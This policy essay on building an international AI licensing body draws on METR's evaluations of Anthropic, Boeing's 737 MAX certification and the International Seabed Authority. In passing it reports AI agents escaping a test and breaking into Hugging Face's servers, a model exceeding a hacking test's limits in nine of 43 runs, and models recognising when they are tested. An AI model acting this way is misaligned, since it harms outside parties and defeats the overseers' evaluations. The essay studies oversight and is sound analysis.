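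Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

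METR had much more access for its next project, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, equal to about two and a half people working full time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they did not ask to try those models themselves. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

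On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions give a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

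METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Only someone who has seen the evidence can judge whether the company redacted it for safety or to protect its lead. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It still acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

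The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also left different impressions. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. A licensing body would often face this problem, because companies near a threshold have the most to gain from careful wording.

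METR has several times agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the case for it. In May, METR (2026) accepted that an earlier model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, without which it would probably have disagreed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A licensing body's charter would have to settle what to do in such cases. It could require the applicant to prove that its model is safe, so that a weak report would mean no licence. If the body only has to believe that the model is safe, a company can file a weak report and leave the evaluators to find the missing evidence.

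Because Anthropic gave evaluators access to its systems, it has received detailed public criticism that less open companies have avoided. As long as access is voluntary, this gives its competitors a reason to keep evaluators out.

### Access that a company can withdraw

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and urged other frontier developers to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.

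On 29 September Anthropic and other companies signed the largely self-regulatory White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that pledge and still choose its evaluator, limit the records the evaluator sees and edit what the evaluator publishes.

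Anthropic went further on 15 October, announcing that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The six evaluators have desks and equipment at the company, but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Having them work on company machines keeps Anthropic's secrets inside the company. It could also let Anthropic see which files the evaluators open and infer what they suspect.

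Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, that it shares a research centre with some of those people, and that the companies it assesses give it access and free use of their models. The evidence on closeness is mixed, since METR has also published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. Gyges makes a stronger case that METR lacks authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

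### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

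OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what information they had shared, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

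The three researchers deny wrongdoing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a month earlier.

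Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to brief an evaluator might still send it something the company has not cleared. Either way, if other employees don't know what they are allowed to tell an evaluator, cautious ones will ask the legal department first, and the evaluator will get slower and more polished answers.

### Boeing and delegated certification

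A regulator can have full legal powers and still depend on a company for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 employees doing this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself.

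The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The plane's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which could push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail to bring the nose back down and could act on a reading from a single sensor.

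In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known. False sensor readings later caused MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

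The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and called the result catastrophic. The certification rules assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play MCAS down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots.

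In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A jury later acquitted the only one of them to stand trial. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and would probably have examined the system more closely if its technical staff had understood the whole of it.

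The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, which is closer to capture than concealment is. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must now review new and critical features before it can delegate their certification, and it approves the people whom a manufacturer appoints to act on the agency's behalf. The law also penalizes managers who pressure those people, and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. An expert panel set up by Congress reported in 2024 that Boeing's reforms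 had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

The case also shows a risk in the proposal to certify national regulators and let them oversee companies. Most countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. If an international AI body relied on the American regulator in the same way, it would also lack any information that regulator had failed to obtain.

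The Boeing case is only partly comparable to AI. Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS was designed to do, so the FAA could have found the problem by asking the right people. AI developers often don't know what their models can do, and an evaluator could see every record and still be unsure, as METR was after eleven weeks. Unlike airliners, models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. An aircraft design poses no danger until it is flown, but a company can use a model for its own research long before release. Regulators can also ground a fleet, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

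In one way, AI should be easier to check than aircraft. An evaluator can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, at a small fraction of the cost of test flights. But this only helps evaluators who have access to the model.

### What would reduce the dependence

A legal right of access would be the most important safeguard, because the others work poorly without it. After METR's November assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorsed the idea that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the rest of the evidence. A licensing body could more simply withhold a licence until it received the records. The right should cover training records and internal tests as well as the model, and it should apply before a company widely uses a new model internally. It must also bind governments, or a leading state could forbid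 its companies to share anything with foreigners.

Companies would object that inspectors could take trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise called managed access. During a challenge inspection, a state may cover sensitive equipment or log off its computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. States have not used these inspections, so nobody knows how well the rule would work. For AI, a company might let evaluators search its training records on site without copying them. The licensing body would need the power to treat an unreasonable refusal as a failed test.

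The body should also choose the evaluators and pay them. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to pick and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. The same plants received all of these changes, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. A second auditor can also check whether a pollution reading is right, which is less often possible for a judgment about an AI model. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to let licensees hire their own evaluators.

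Independent testing needs staff and computers as well as rights. METR's November assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. If each of 20 applications a year needed four such assessments, they would take 2,200 person-weeks, or 50 evaluators working 44 weeks each. The body in the earlier example has 60 evaluators, so it could do this work but would have little time for unexpected problems.

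The body's own tests might find things that a company had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs. But those actions affected real people and organisations, because the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. For most tests, the body should therefore have its own staff control the test but leave the weights on the developer's secure computers, because copying them to a central laboratory would create the most valuable target in the industry.

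A duty to report incidents would reveal failures that tests miss. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. But a company can only report what it finds, so a reporting duty alone could reward companies that don't look. The licence should also require regular searches of the company's records and let the licensing body repeat those searches on a random sample. Smaller penalties for self-reported incidents would help, as long as the body could revoke a company's licence for hiding one.

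Employees may be the only people who can tell the body that a company has left something out. The California law protects safety staff who warn state or federal authorities, or certain people within the company, about catastrophic risks. It does not protect warnings to private evaluators, so it would probably not have covered contact with METR. An AI body's charter should protect anyone who answers its evaluators' questions in good faith, even if they misjudge what is confidential. It should also ban retaliation through pay and promotion, which was still possible after Boeing's reforms.

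Whistleblower protection is harder to arrange internationally than within one country. If an American engineer gave a company's training methods to an official from China, the US government might well call it espionage, even if the body's charter allowed it. The body could limit the risk by letting employees report only to a small office whose staff had agreed to strict secrecy and a long waiting period before taking another job. Board members would see the office's conclusions but not the documents. This would reassure companies and their home states, but other members would have to trust the office, and a leading state that influenced its staff could suppress a complaint.

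Publishing the reasons for redactions would make abuse easier to spot, even though the evidence itself would stay hidden. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that others can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was careful or lenient toward the company. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and METR found that describing a redaction clearly can itself give away the secret.

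The licensing body should make the final decision on redactions, after hearing the company's reasons. It should publish the general reason for each redaction and say whether the licence depended on the hidden evidence. Most redactions could expire after a year or two, because training methods lose their commercial value quickly. Ways of defeating a model's safeguards would have to stay secret for as long as anyone used the model.

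## A licensing body already at work: the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica, already does for deep-sea mining much of what a licensing body would do for AI. It decides which companies may look for minerals on the deep seabed beyond national waters, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats as the common heritage of humankind. The Authority has more than 170 members, but the United States has never joined. By July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A contract normally runs for 15 years and gives its holder the exclusive right to explore one stretch of seabed, but nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially.

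### From sponsor to contract

A company cannot apply unless a member state sponsors it and agrees to supervise it. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court that hears cases about the Authority, held that a sponsor must do its best to make the company obey the rules but is not automatically liable for damage the company causes. The court applied the same duties to rich and poor states, partly to stop companies from looking for the most lenient sponsor.

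Companies still have considerable choice over which state sponsors them. UK Seabed Resources, which Britain sponsored in 2012, belonged to the British subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, an American arms company whose own government could not sponsor it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds contracts through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. Nauru has about 12,000 people, so its officials probably depend on the firm for much of what they know about the firm's work.

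The application goes first to the Legal and Technical Commission, a group of 41 experts whom governments nominate and the Authority's Council elects. The Commission checks the applicant's money and skills, its plan of work and its environmental studies. The Authority received the British application on 23 May 2012, and the Commission finished its *Report and recommendations of the Legal and Technical Commission* (International Seabed Authority, 2012) only eight weeks later. The Council, which makes the final decision, approved the plan before the end of July.

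### Seats for consumers, investors and exporters

A second treaty, the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), divides the Council's 36 seats among five groups. It also sorts most of the members into four chambers, whose votes count separately.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Voting chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the metals | Its own |
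| B | 4 | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | Its own |
| C | 4 | Major exporters of the metals from land | Its own |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands | Shared with the developing states in Group E |
| E | 18 | States elected for regional balance | Developing states share a chamber with Group D; the others have none |

The country that had the largest economy in 1994, the United States, is entitled to a seat in Group A if it wants one. Members elected Italy to the group in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined, according to Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle (2026), in *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*.

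The investors in Group B have a more direct interest in licensing than the IAEA's designated members usually have in a safeguards case. France, Germany and South Korea, which won seats in the group at the same election, all hold exploration contracts themselves or through public institutes. But an investment does not determine how a government votes, and France and Germany have both called for a halt to plans for commercial mining.

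### How hard it is to refuse

If the Commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members present and voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the application normally succeeds after 60 days, though the Council can extend the deadline.

Without a favourable recommendation, the Council can approve the application only under its ordinary voting rule, which requires two-thirds of the votes and lets a majority in any one chamber block approval. The table's figures apply if all 36 members vote and the developing states' chamber has 21 members, which leaves three states with no chamber.

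| | Commission recommends approval | Commission does not recommend approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest supporters who can secure a contract | 2, if they share a four-member chamber | 24 |
| Fewest opponents who can prevent one | 24, with a majority in each chamber | 3, if they share a four-member chamber |
| 20 members against, 16 in favour | Approved | Refused |
| The Council takes no decision | Approved | No contract |

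An applicant with a favourable recommendation can therefore get its contract even if members vote 34 to two against it. If both supporters sit in Group B, the two opponents there are only half the chamber, not the majority needed to reject the application. If each member independently had an 80% chance of opposing an application, an average of 29 of the 36 would vote against it, but it would still be approved about 45% of the time. Governments don't decide independently, so this is only a rough guide.

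Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), which argued against approving any mining before the rules were ready, treats an abstention as helping the applicant. That seems wrong, because under the treaty only members "present and voting" count, which normally excludes abstainers. Abstentions can still matter, because if two members of a four-member chamber abstain, a single supporter can save the application by tying the vote.

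The sponsoring state can count as a supporter of its own application. Under the original 1982 convention, the Council could reject a recommended application only by consensus, and the sponsor's objection could not block that consensus. The 1994 agreement replaced consensus with the two-thirds rule and no longer excludes the sponsor. A sponsor in a four-member chamber now needs one ally to block a rejection, but would need two if it could not vote.

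The rule gives the Commission great power over applications. The Commission decides by a majority of the members voting, and 33 of its 41 members took part in its session in early 2026, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026). If all 33 had voted on an application, 17 experts could have cut the number of states whose support it needed from 24 to two.

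Industrial countries had a decent reason to want default approval. They feared that a political majority would refuse their companies whatever the merits. According to a 1992 negotiating record quoted by Pew, the procedure should ensure that access "would not be denied" to applicants the Commission found qualified under the Authority's rules. Default approval was therefore partly a safeguard against capture by hostile states. But it moved the opportunity for capture to the Commission, where fewer people decide and outsiders see less.

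If the Authority always required positive approval, three investor states could keep out a newcomer that threatened their own contractors. An AI body with a chamber for states that host frontier developers would give those states the same power. A better rule would drop the chambers and require a simple majority of all members for a licence. With 36 members voting, an applicant would need 19 votes, and its opponents would need 18 to block it. If the body missed its deadline, the applicant would remain unlicensed but could ask a court to order a decision.

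### The clock that Nauru started

Companies need a separate approval to mine, and the Authority has been writing the rules for that approval, known as the mining code, since 2014. Under the 1994 agreement, if a company intends to apply, its state can demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan. Nauru made this demand in 2021 for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), The Metals Company's subsidiary there, and the deadline passed in July 2023.

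Governments disagreed about whether those words allow a refusal. According to Pew's notes, twelve, including Brazil, France and Germany, backed or suggested ways to keep the Commission from recommending approval before the code was ready. Without that recommendation, the ordinary voting rule would have applied. Nine others, including China, Japan, Norway and Nauru, raised concerns about changing the normal procedure, and some defended the Commission's independence. The Council agreed that the Commission did not have to make a recommendation, but did not forbid it from making one.

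No company has applied to the Authority to mine, so nobody has tested the clause. But one small state and its contractor set a deadline for the whole organisation. An AI company could do the same if a treaty promised provisional licences whenever the tests were late.

In July 2026 the Council again failed to finish the code. Members still disagree about how to share the income and which kinds of deposit the code should cover. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that talks will resume in March 2027. By the July session, 46 countries, more than a quarter of the membership, had called for a moratorium or a pause.

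### What the record shows

The Council appears never to have rejected an application that the Commission recommended. It approved all seven requests to extend exploration contracts in December 2021, according to a record published by the Bangladesh Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and all three such requests in July 2026. Applications for new contracts take longer. A request from Impossible Metals, sponsored by Bahrain, was still pending in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026).

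This record is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. The Commission questions applicants before it reports, so they may fix or withdraw a poor plan before the Council sees it. The treaty also requires an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith but, for reasons beyond its control, could not prepare for mining. Nearly every contractor can claim this while there is no mining code. The Commission reported in July that many contractors had spent far less than planned, and that they blamed the missing rules.

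Outsiders cannot check how hard the Commission looked, because it normally meets in private. It has a reason to, since it handles confidential data about where the minerals are. The Council has less reason, but on 24 July it negotiated its response to the Commission's reports in private and adopted the decision without discussing it in open session. Tsioumanis and colleagues describe dismay among members and observers at several decisions made this way.

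The convention bars Commission members from having a financial interest in seabed mining. But scientists from public institutes that explore the seabed have served on the Commission, and a government salary may not count as one. These scientists are among the few people who know the subject. No public evidence shows that any of them favoured an employer, though private meetings would make favouritism hard to detect. Poorer countries have trouble sending their own experts because the fund that pays for their travel is repeatedly overdrawn.

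The Authority still gets most of its money from its members' dues. Its Secretary-General proposed a budget of $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028 together. Contractors pay application fees and an annual charge on each contract. At $80,000 a contract, the annual charge would raise about $2.5 million, or 16% of a year's budget, far below the share that medicines regulators get from industry. But under the 1994 agreement, members owe dues only until the Authority has enough money from other sources, which in practice means mining. Approving mines would therefore free the members who vote on them from paying dues, and in July 49 members were at least two years behind on theirs.

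### What critics allege

The most serious accusation is that, from 2007 onwards, the Authority's staff gave people behind The Metals Company information about valuable areas reserved for developing countries. The New York Times reported this in August 2022, based on internal documents and interviews. The company later obtained rights in those areas through Nauru and Tonga. The Authority and the company said they had acted properly. An applicant sponsored by a developing country may seek a reserved area, and it needs some data to choose one. It is unclear whether other applicants could have had the same data at the same time.

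Critics also accused Michael Lodge, the British lawyer who led the secretariat from 2017 to 2024, of being too close to the industry. He appeared in a promotional video for the company in 2018. In 2023 a German minister complained that he was interfering in the Council's debate on mining applications, which Lodge denied. Before the 2024 election for Secretary-General, The New York Times reported that a diplomat supporting Lodge had tried to persuade the rival candidate, Leticia Carvalho, to withdraw in return for a senior job. Lodge said he had nothing to do with it.

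The video shows poor judgment, but neither it nor the German complaint shows that a company got a contract it should not have had. The data would matter more because they could have given one applicant an advantage, though such an advantage alone would not prove capture.

Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, won the election and took office in January 2025. The Authority has since become more willing to confront contractors. The Commission now names contractors whose performance needs attention, and in July 2026 the Council asked for the names to keep appearing in an annual report. Members also discussed, but have not yet adopted, a policy to protect whistleblowers, and several want UN auditors to examine the accounts.

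The new leadership has also drawn complaints. The Authority's Finance Committee said in July that the secretariat might have exceeded the limit on moving money between budget lines, and members called for it to answer the committee's questions more fully. Carvalho denied exceeding the limit and pointed to the auditors' report. Staff whom the Authority dismissed in January 2025 have also brought cases against it. These are mostly disputes about management, and none suggests that a company controls the secretariat.

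### The company that found another regulator

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would ask the United States, instead of the Authority, for permission to mine. A month later President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits under a 1980 law that covers international waters. NOAA, the American agency responsible for the oceans, began considering The Metals Company's applications for many of the areas where the Authority had given the company's subsidiaries exclusive rights to explore.

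The Council responded in July 2025 by ordering an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their contracts. The Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors, and every one replied that it had nothing to report. The Commission then singled out NORI and its sister company in Tonga. In June 2026 both companies brought a case against the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls it the Chamber's first contentious case.

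The companies wanted the court to suspend the inquiry. It declined, but on 18 July it ordered the Authority to respect due process and explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). The court can only check whether the procedure was fair; it cannot replace the Authority's judgment with its own. An AI licensing body should have a court like this, because companies also need protection from a regulator that their rivals have captured.

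Two days later the Council extended NORI's expiring contract for up to five years. Several governments said the extension would not affect the outcome of the inquiry. Costa Rica and Chile argued that a contractor's record of compliance should count in such decisions, but the Council followed the Commission's recommendation, so the company kept its rights under the international system while applying to leave it.

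Greenpeace said that the American application drew on data NORI had collected under its international contract. If so, the Authority's contract helped NORI prepare to leave the Authority's system. Areas sought in applications under American law also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of Austria, reserved for the Authority's future mining arm.

NOAA had not approved any application by July. On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies have followed, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which cleared an early stage of the American process in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application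 in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). Conservation groups sued NOAA in September for advancing The Metals Company's exploration application without publishing its supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

The Metals Company's exit is evidence that it does not control the Authority. If it did, it would have got the mining code it wanted and stayed. It left because the code was delayed and a friendlier regulator became available.

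But an applicant that can leave has influence even if it controls nobody. The Authority may lose the company and any royalties if it is strict, and other contractors will expect the same treatment if it is lenient. The public record doesn't show whether the Council extended NORI's contract purely because the treaty required it or partly because members feared pushing the company out. An AI body would face this problem whenever it threatened to refuse a licence to a company that another government was willing to license.

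The Authority's members have not agreed on how to respond to companies that mine without its permission. They could punish those companies by refusing to buy the metals, or by stopping their own citizens and firms from helping. Campaigners at the July meeting suggested a blacklist. Members instead discussed asking the court for an opinion on the law, and could not agree even on that. An AI treaty should set the penalty for unlicensed models before any company leaves the licensing system, because afterwards every member will have customers and suppliers to protect.

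### What would carry over to AI

State sponsorship would be useful for AI because somebody has to supervise a developer between international reviews. The sponsor should be the state that can stop the training run. After 31 contracts, the Authority's members still disagree about what it means for a state to have "effective control" of a contractor. An AI body could settle more of this at the start by requiring consent from both the state that hosts the data centre and the state where the developer has its headquarters. A developer could not then avoid supervision by setting up a subsidiary in a small country.

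A separate expert commission like the Authority's would also suit an AI licensing body, with members disclosing their employers as they would on a standards committee. Its recommendation should not bind the board. Much of its work would have to stay private, but it could publish how many members voted each way and why the minority disagreed.

An AI licensing body should not copy the Seabed Authority's rule of default approval after sixty days of silence. That rule might be acceptable for exploration contracts, which mostly allow a company to survey the seabed and take samples, because commercial mining needs another decision years later. An AI licence could allow a company to release a frontier model within days, perhaps irreversibly.

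Exclusive rights would not carry over either. A mining company wants the Authority's approval in large part because a contract keeps competitors off its area, which investors value. An AI licence would give its holder no territory, and rivals could get licences too. The body would have to offer something else, most obviously access to members' markets and to advanced chips. Chips might make leaving harder for an AI company than for a miner, since a ship can sail under another country's permit but few countries can supply a frontier data centre. This would work only if those countries were members, because a company could otherwise leave for one of them, as The Metals Company left for the largest country outside the Authority.

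## Safeguards for the whole body, and the risk that leading states stay out

The Metals Company avoided a slow regulator by turning to another one. Within a single organisation, governments and companies can similarly switch to another route of influence when one closes. An AI licensing body therefore needs safeguards that work together, but each added safeguard gives leading states another reason not to join.

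### When one route closes

Suppose a government wants a licence for a national company whose model did badly in some tests. It could win over the board with €50 million of aid to other members. It could give the body €10 million earmarked for evaluations that the model is likely to pass. Or it could lend the body an evaluator for €300,000 a year and rely on that person's career worries. If the body bans staff loans, the cheapest remaining option costs €10 million, which is still a small sum for a government with a frontier AI industry. If it bans earmarked money but still allows staff loans, influence can still be bought for €300,000 a year.

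Erin Graham describes a shift of this kind in *Transforming International Institutions* (2023). UN members adopted rules that let donors earmark their voluntary contributions. The rules looked minor at the time, but as these contributions grew, donors took over control of much of the UN's work from assemblies where every state has a vote. In Graham's account, nobody planned this. Rich countries could pay for what they wanted without winning back a majority in the assemblies.

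Closing one route to capture helps because the others cannot fully replace it. An evaluator on loan can soften a test or take home a secret, but cannot stop the members from amending the charter. A government with a veto can block the amendment, but the veto won't help it learn how a competitor trains its models. Closing a route also helps if the remaining routes are easier to see. A government would find it much harder to hide payments to a dozen delegations than a private request to one evaluator. It makes sense to start with the routes that are easy to use and hard to detect.

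### One application in two bodies

Suppose a company in state A applies to release a model that is safe in most respects but, in about one attempt out of ten, gives dangerous help to someone trying to make a pathogen. One version of the licensing body has 30 members with equal votes but relies on borrowed staff and earmarked money. The other has the five members from the earlier example, with votes weighted by computing power, but employs its own staff and has its own income from a levy on chips.

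| Step | Equal votes, borrowed staff, earmarked money | Weighted votes, own staff and income |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | A's grant pays for hacking tests, which leaves money for five attempts at the biology test | Staff set their own priorities and make 100 attempts |
| Running the tests | A specialist on loan from A's government leads the work | Permanent staff do the work, and a colleague from another state repeats it |
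| Reporting | The report finds no clear evidence of danger | The report says the model failed |
| Voting | Members approve the licence by 24 votes to 6 | A and D approve it with 52% of the votes |
| What outsiders see | A clean report and a large majority | A board that overruled its own experts |

In the equal-vote body, five attempts would miss the problem 59% of the time even if the specialist were honest. If the attempts did reveal it, the specialist could still call one bad answer out of five inconclusive. The 24 members who then vote for the licence may not want to help A. In the weighted-vote body, 100 attempts would almost certainly reveal the problem, but A needs only one ally willing to ignore it.

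Someone who looked only at the votes would therefore worry about the wrong body. If a recusal rule made A stand aside, the weighted-vote body would refuse the licence, because B, C and E together have 48 points against D's 12. The equal-vote body would still approve it, by 23 to 6.

Outsiders can see what went wrong in the weighted-vote body, but this advantage may not last. After the board has overruled the evaluators two or three times, the evaluators may start writing reports that it can accept, much as Clark and Dolan suspected World Bank staff of doing.

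The body would be better protected if it combined equal votes with permanent staff and independent income. The company would still hold much of the evidence, and A could still try to buy votes, but influencing the body in either way would be harder than lending it one evaluator. However, A would have only one vote in 30 over an industry that it hosts, so it might prefer to stay outside.

### Reasons, appeals and evaluation

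Some safeguards apply to every route to capture. The simplest is to make the board publish its reasons for each decision, including why it departed from its evaluators' advice or from an earlier case. In the weighted-vote body, A and D would have to explain publicly why a failed test did not matter. In the equal-vote body, the board would just repeat a weak report unless it also had to state how many attempts the evaluators made and who paid for them.

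Published reasons are especially useful because bias would be hard to detect from approval totals alone. Suppose the body decides 20 applications in a year, approving nine of the ten from A's companies and six of the ten from everyone else's. Even if it treated all applicants alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large in A's favour about 15% of the time. If the second year's results were the same, the probability for the two years combined would be about 3%. With published reasons, a critic could compare two similar applications immediately. Whoever drafts the reasons or decides what to keep secret could capture this safeguard, so members who voted against a decision should be able to publish their own reasons.

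An appeal tribunal could cancel a decision that broke the rules and send it back to the board. The easiest way to capture a tribunal is to block the appointment of its judges. At the World Trade Organization, every member had to agree to appointments to the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes. The United States objected to how the body's judges interpreted trade law, a complaint some other members partly shared, and the consensus rule let it block new appointments alone. By December 2019 only one of the seven judges was left, and an appeal needed three. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a tribunal that cannot hear the appeal.

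An AI body could avoid this by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive, and by drawing new judges by lot from an agreed list if members miss the deadline for appointing them. It could not fully protect its judges from states outside the organisation. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, which it has never joined. Appeals would also have to be quick, because a year is a long time in the development of frontier models, and a company with many lawyers could use long appeals to wear down a small regulator.

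The IMF has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001. The Fund's board appoints the director for a single six-year term, and the director cannot take a regular job at the Fund afterwards. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the office reported frankly that the Fund had given few clear warnings about growing dangers in the largest economies, partly because of groupthink and partly because some staff were reluctant to criticise powerful members.

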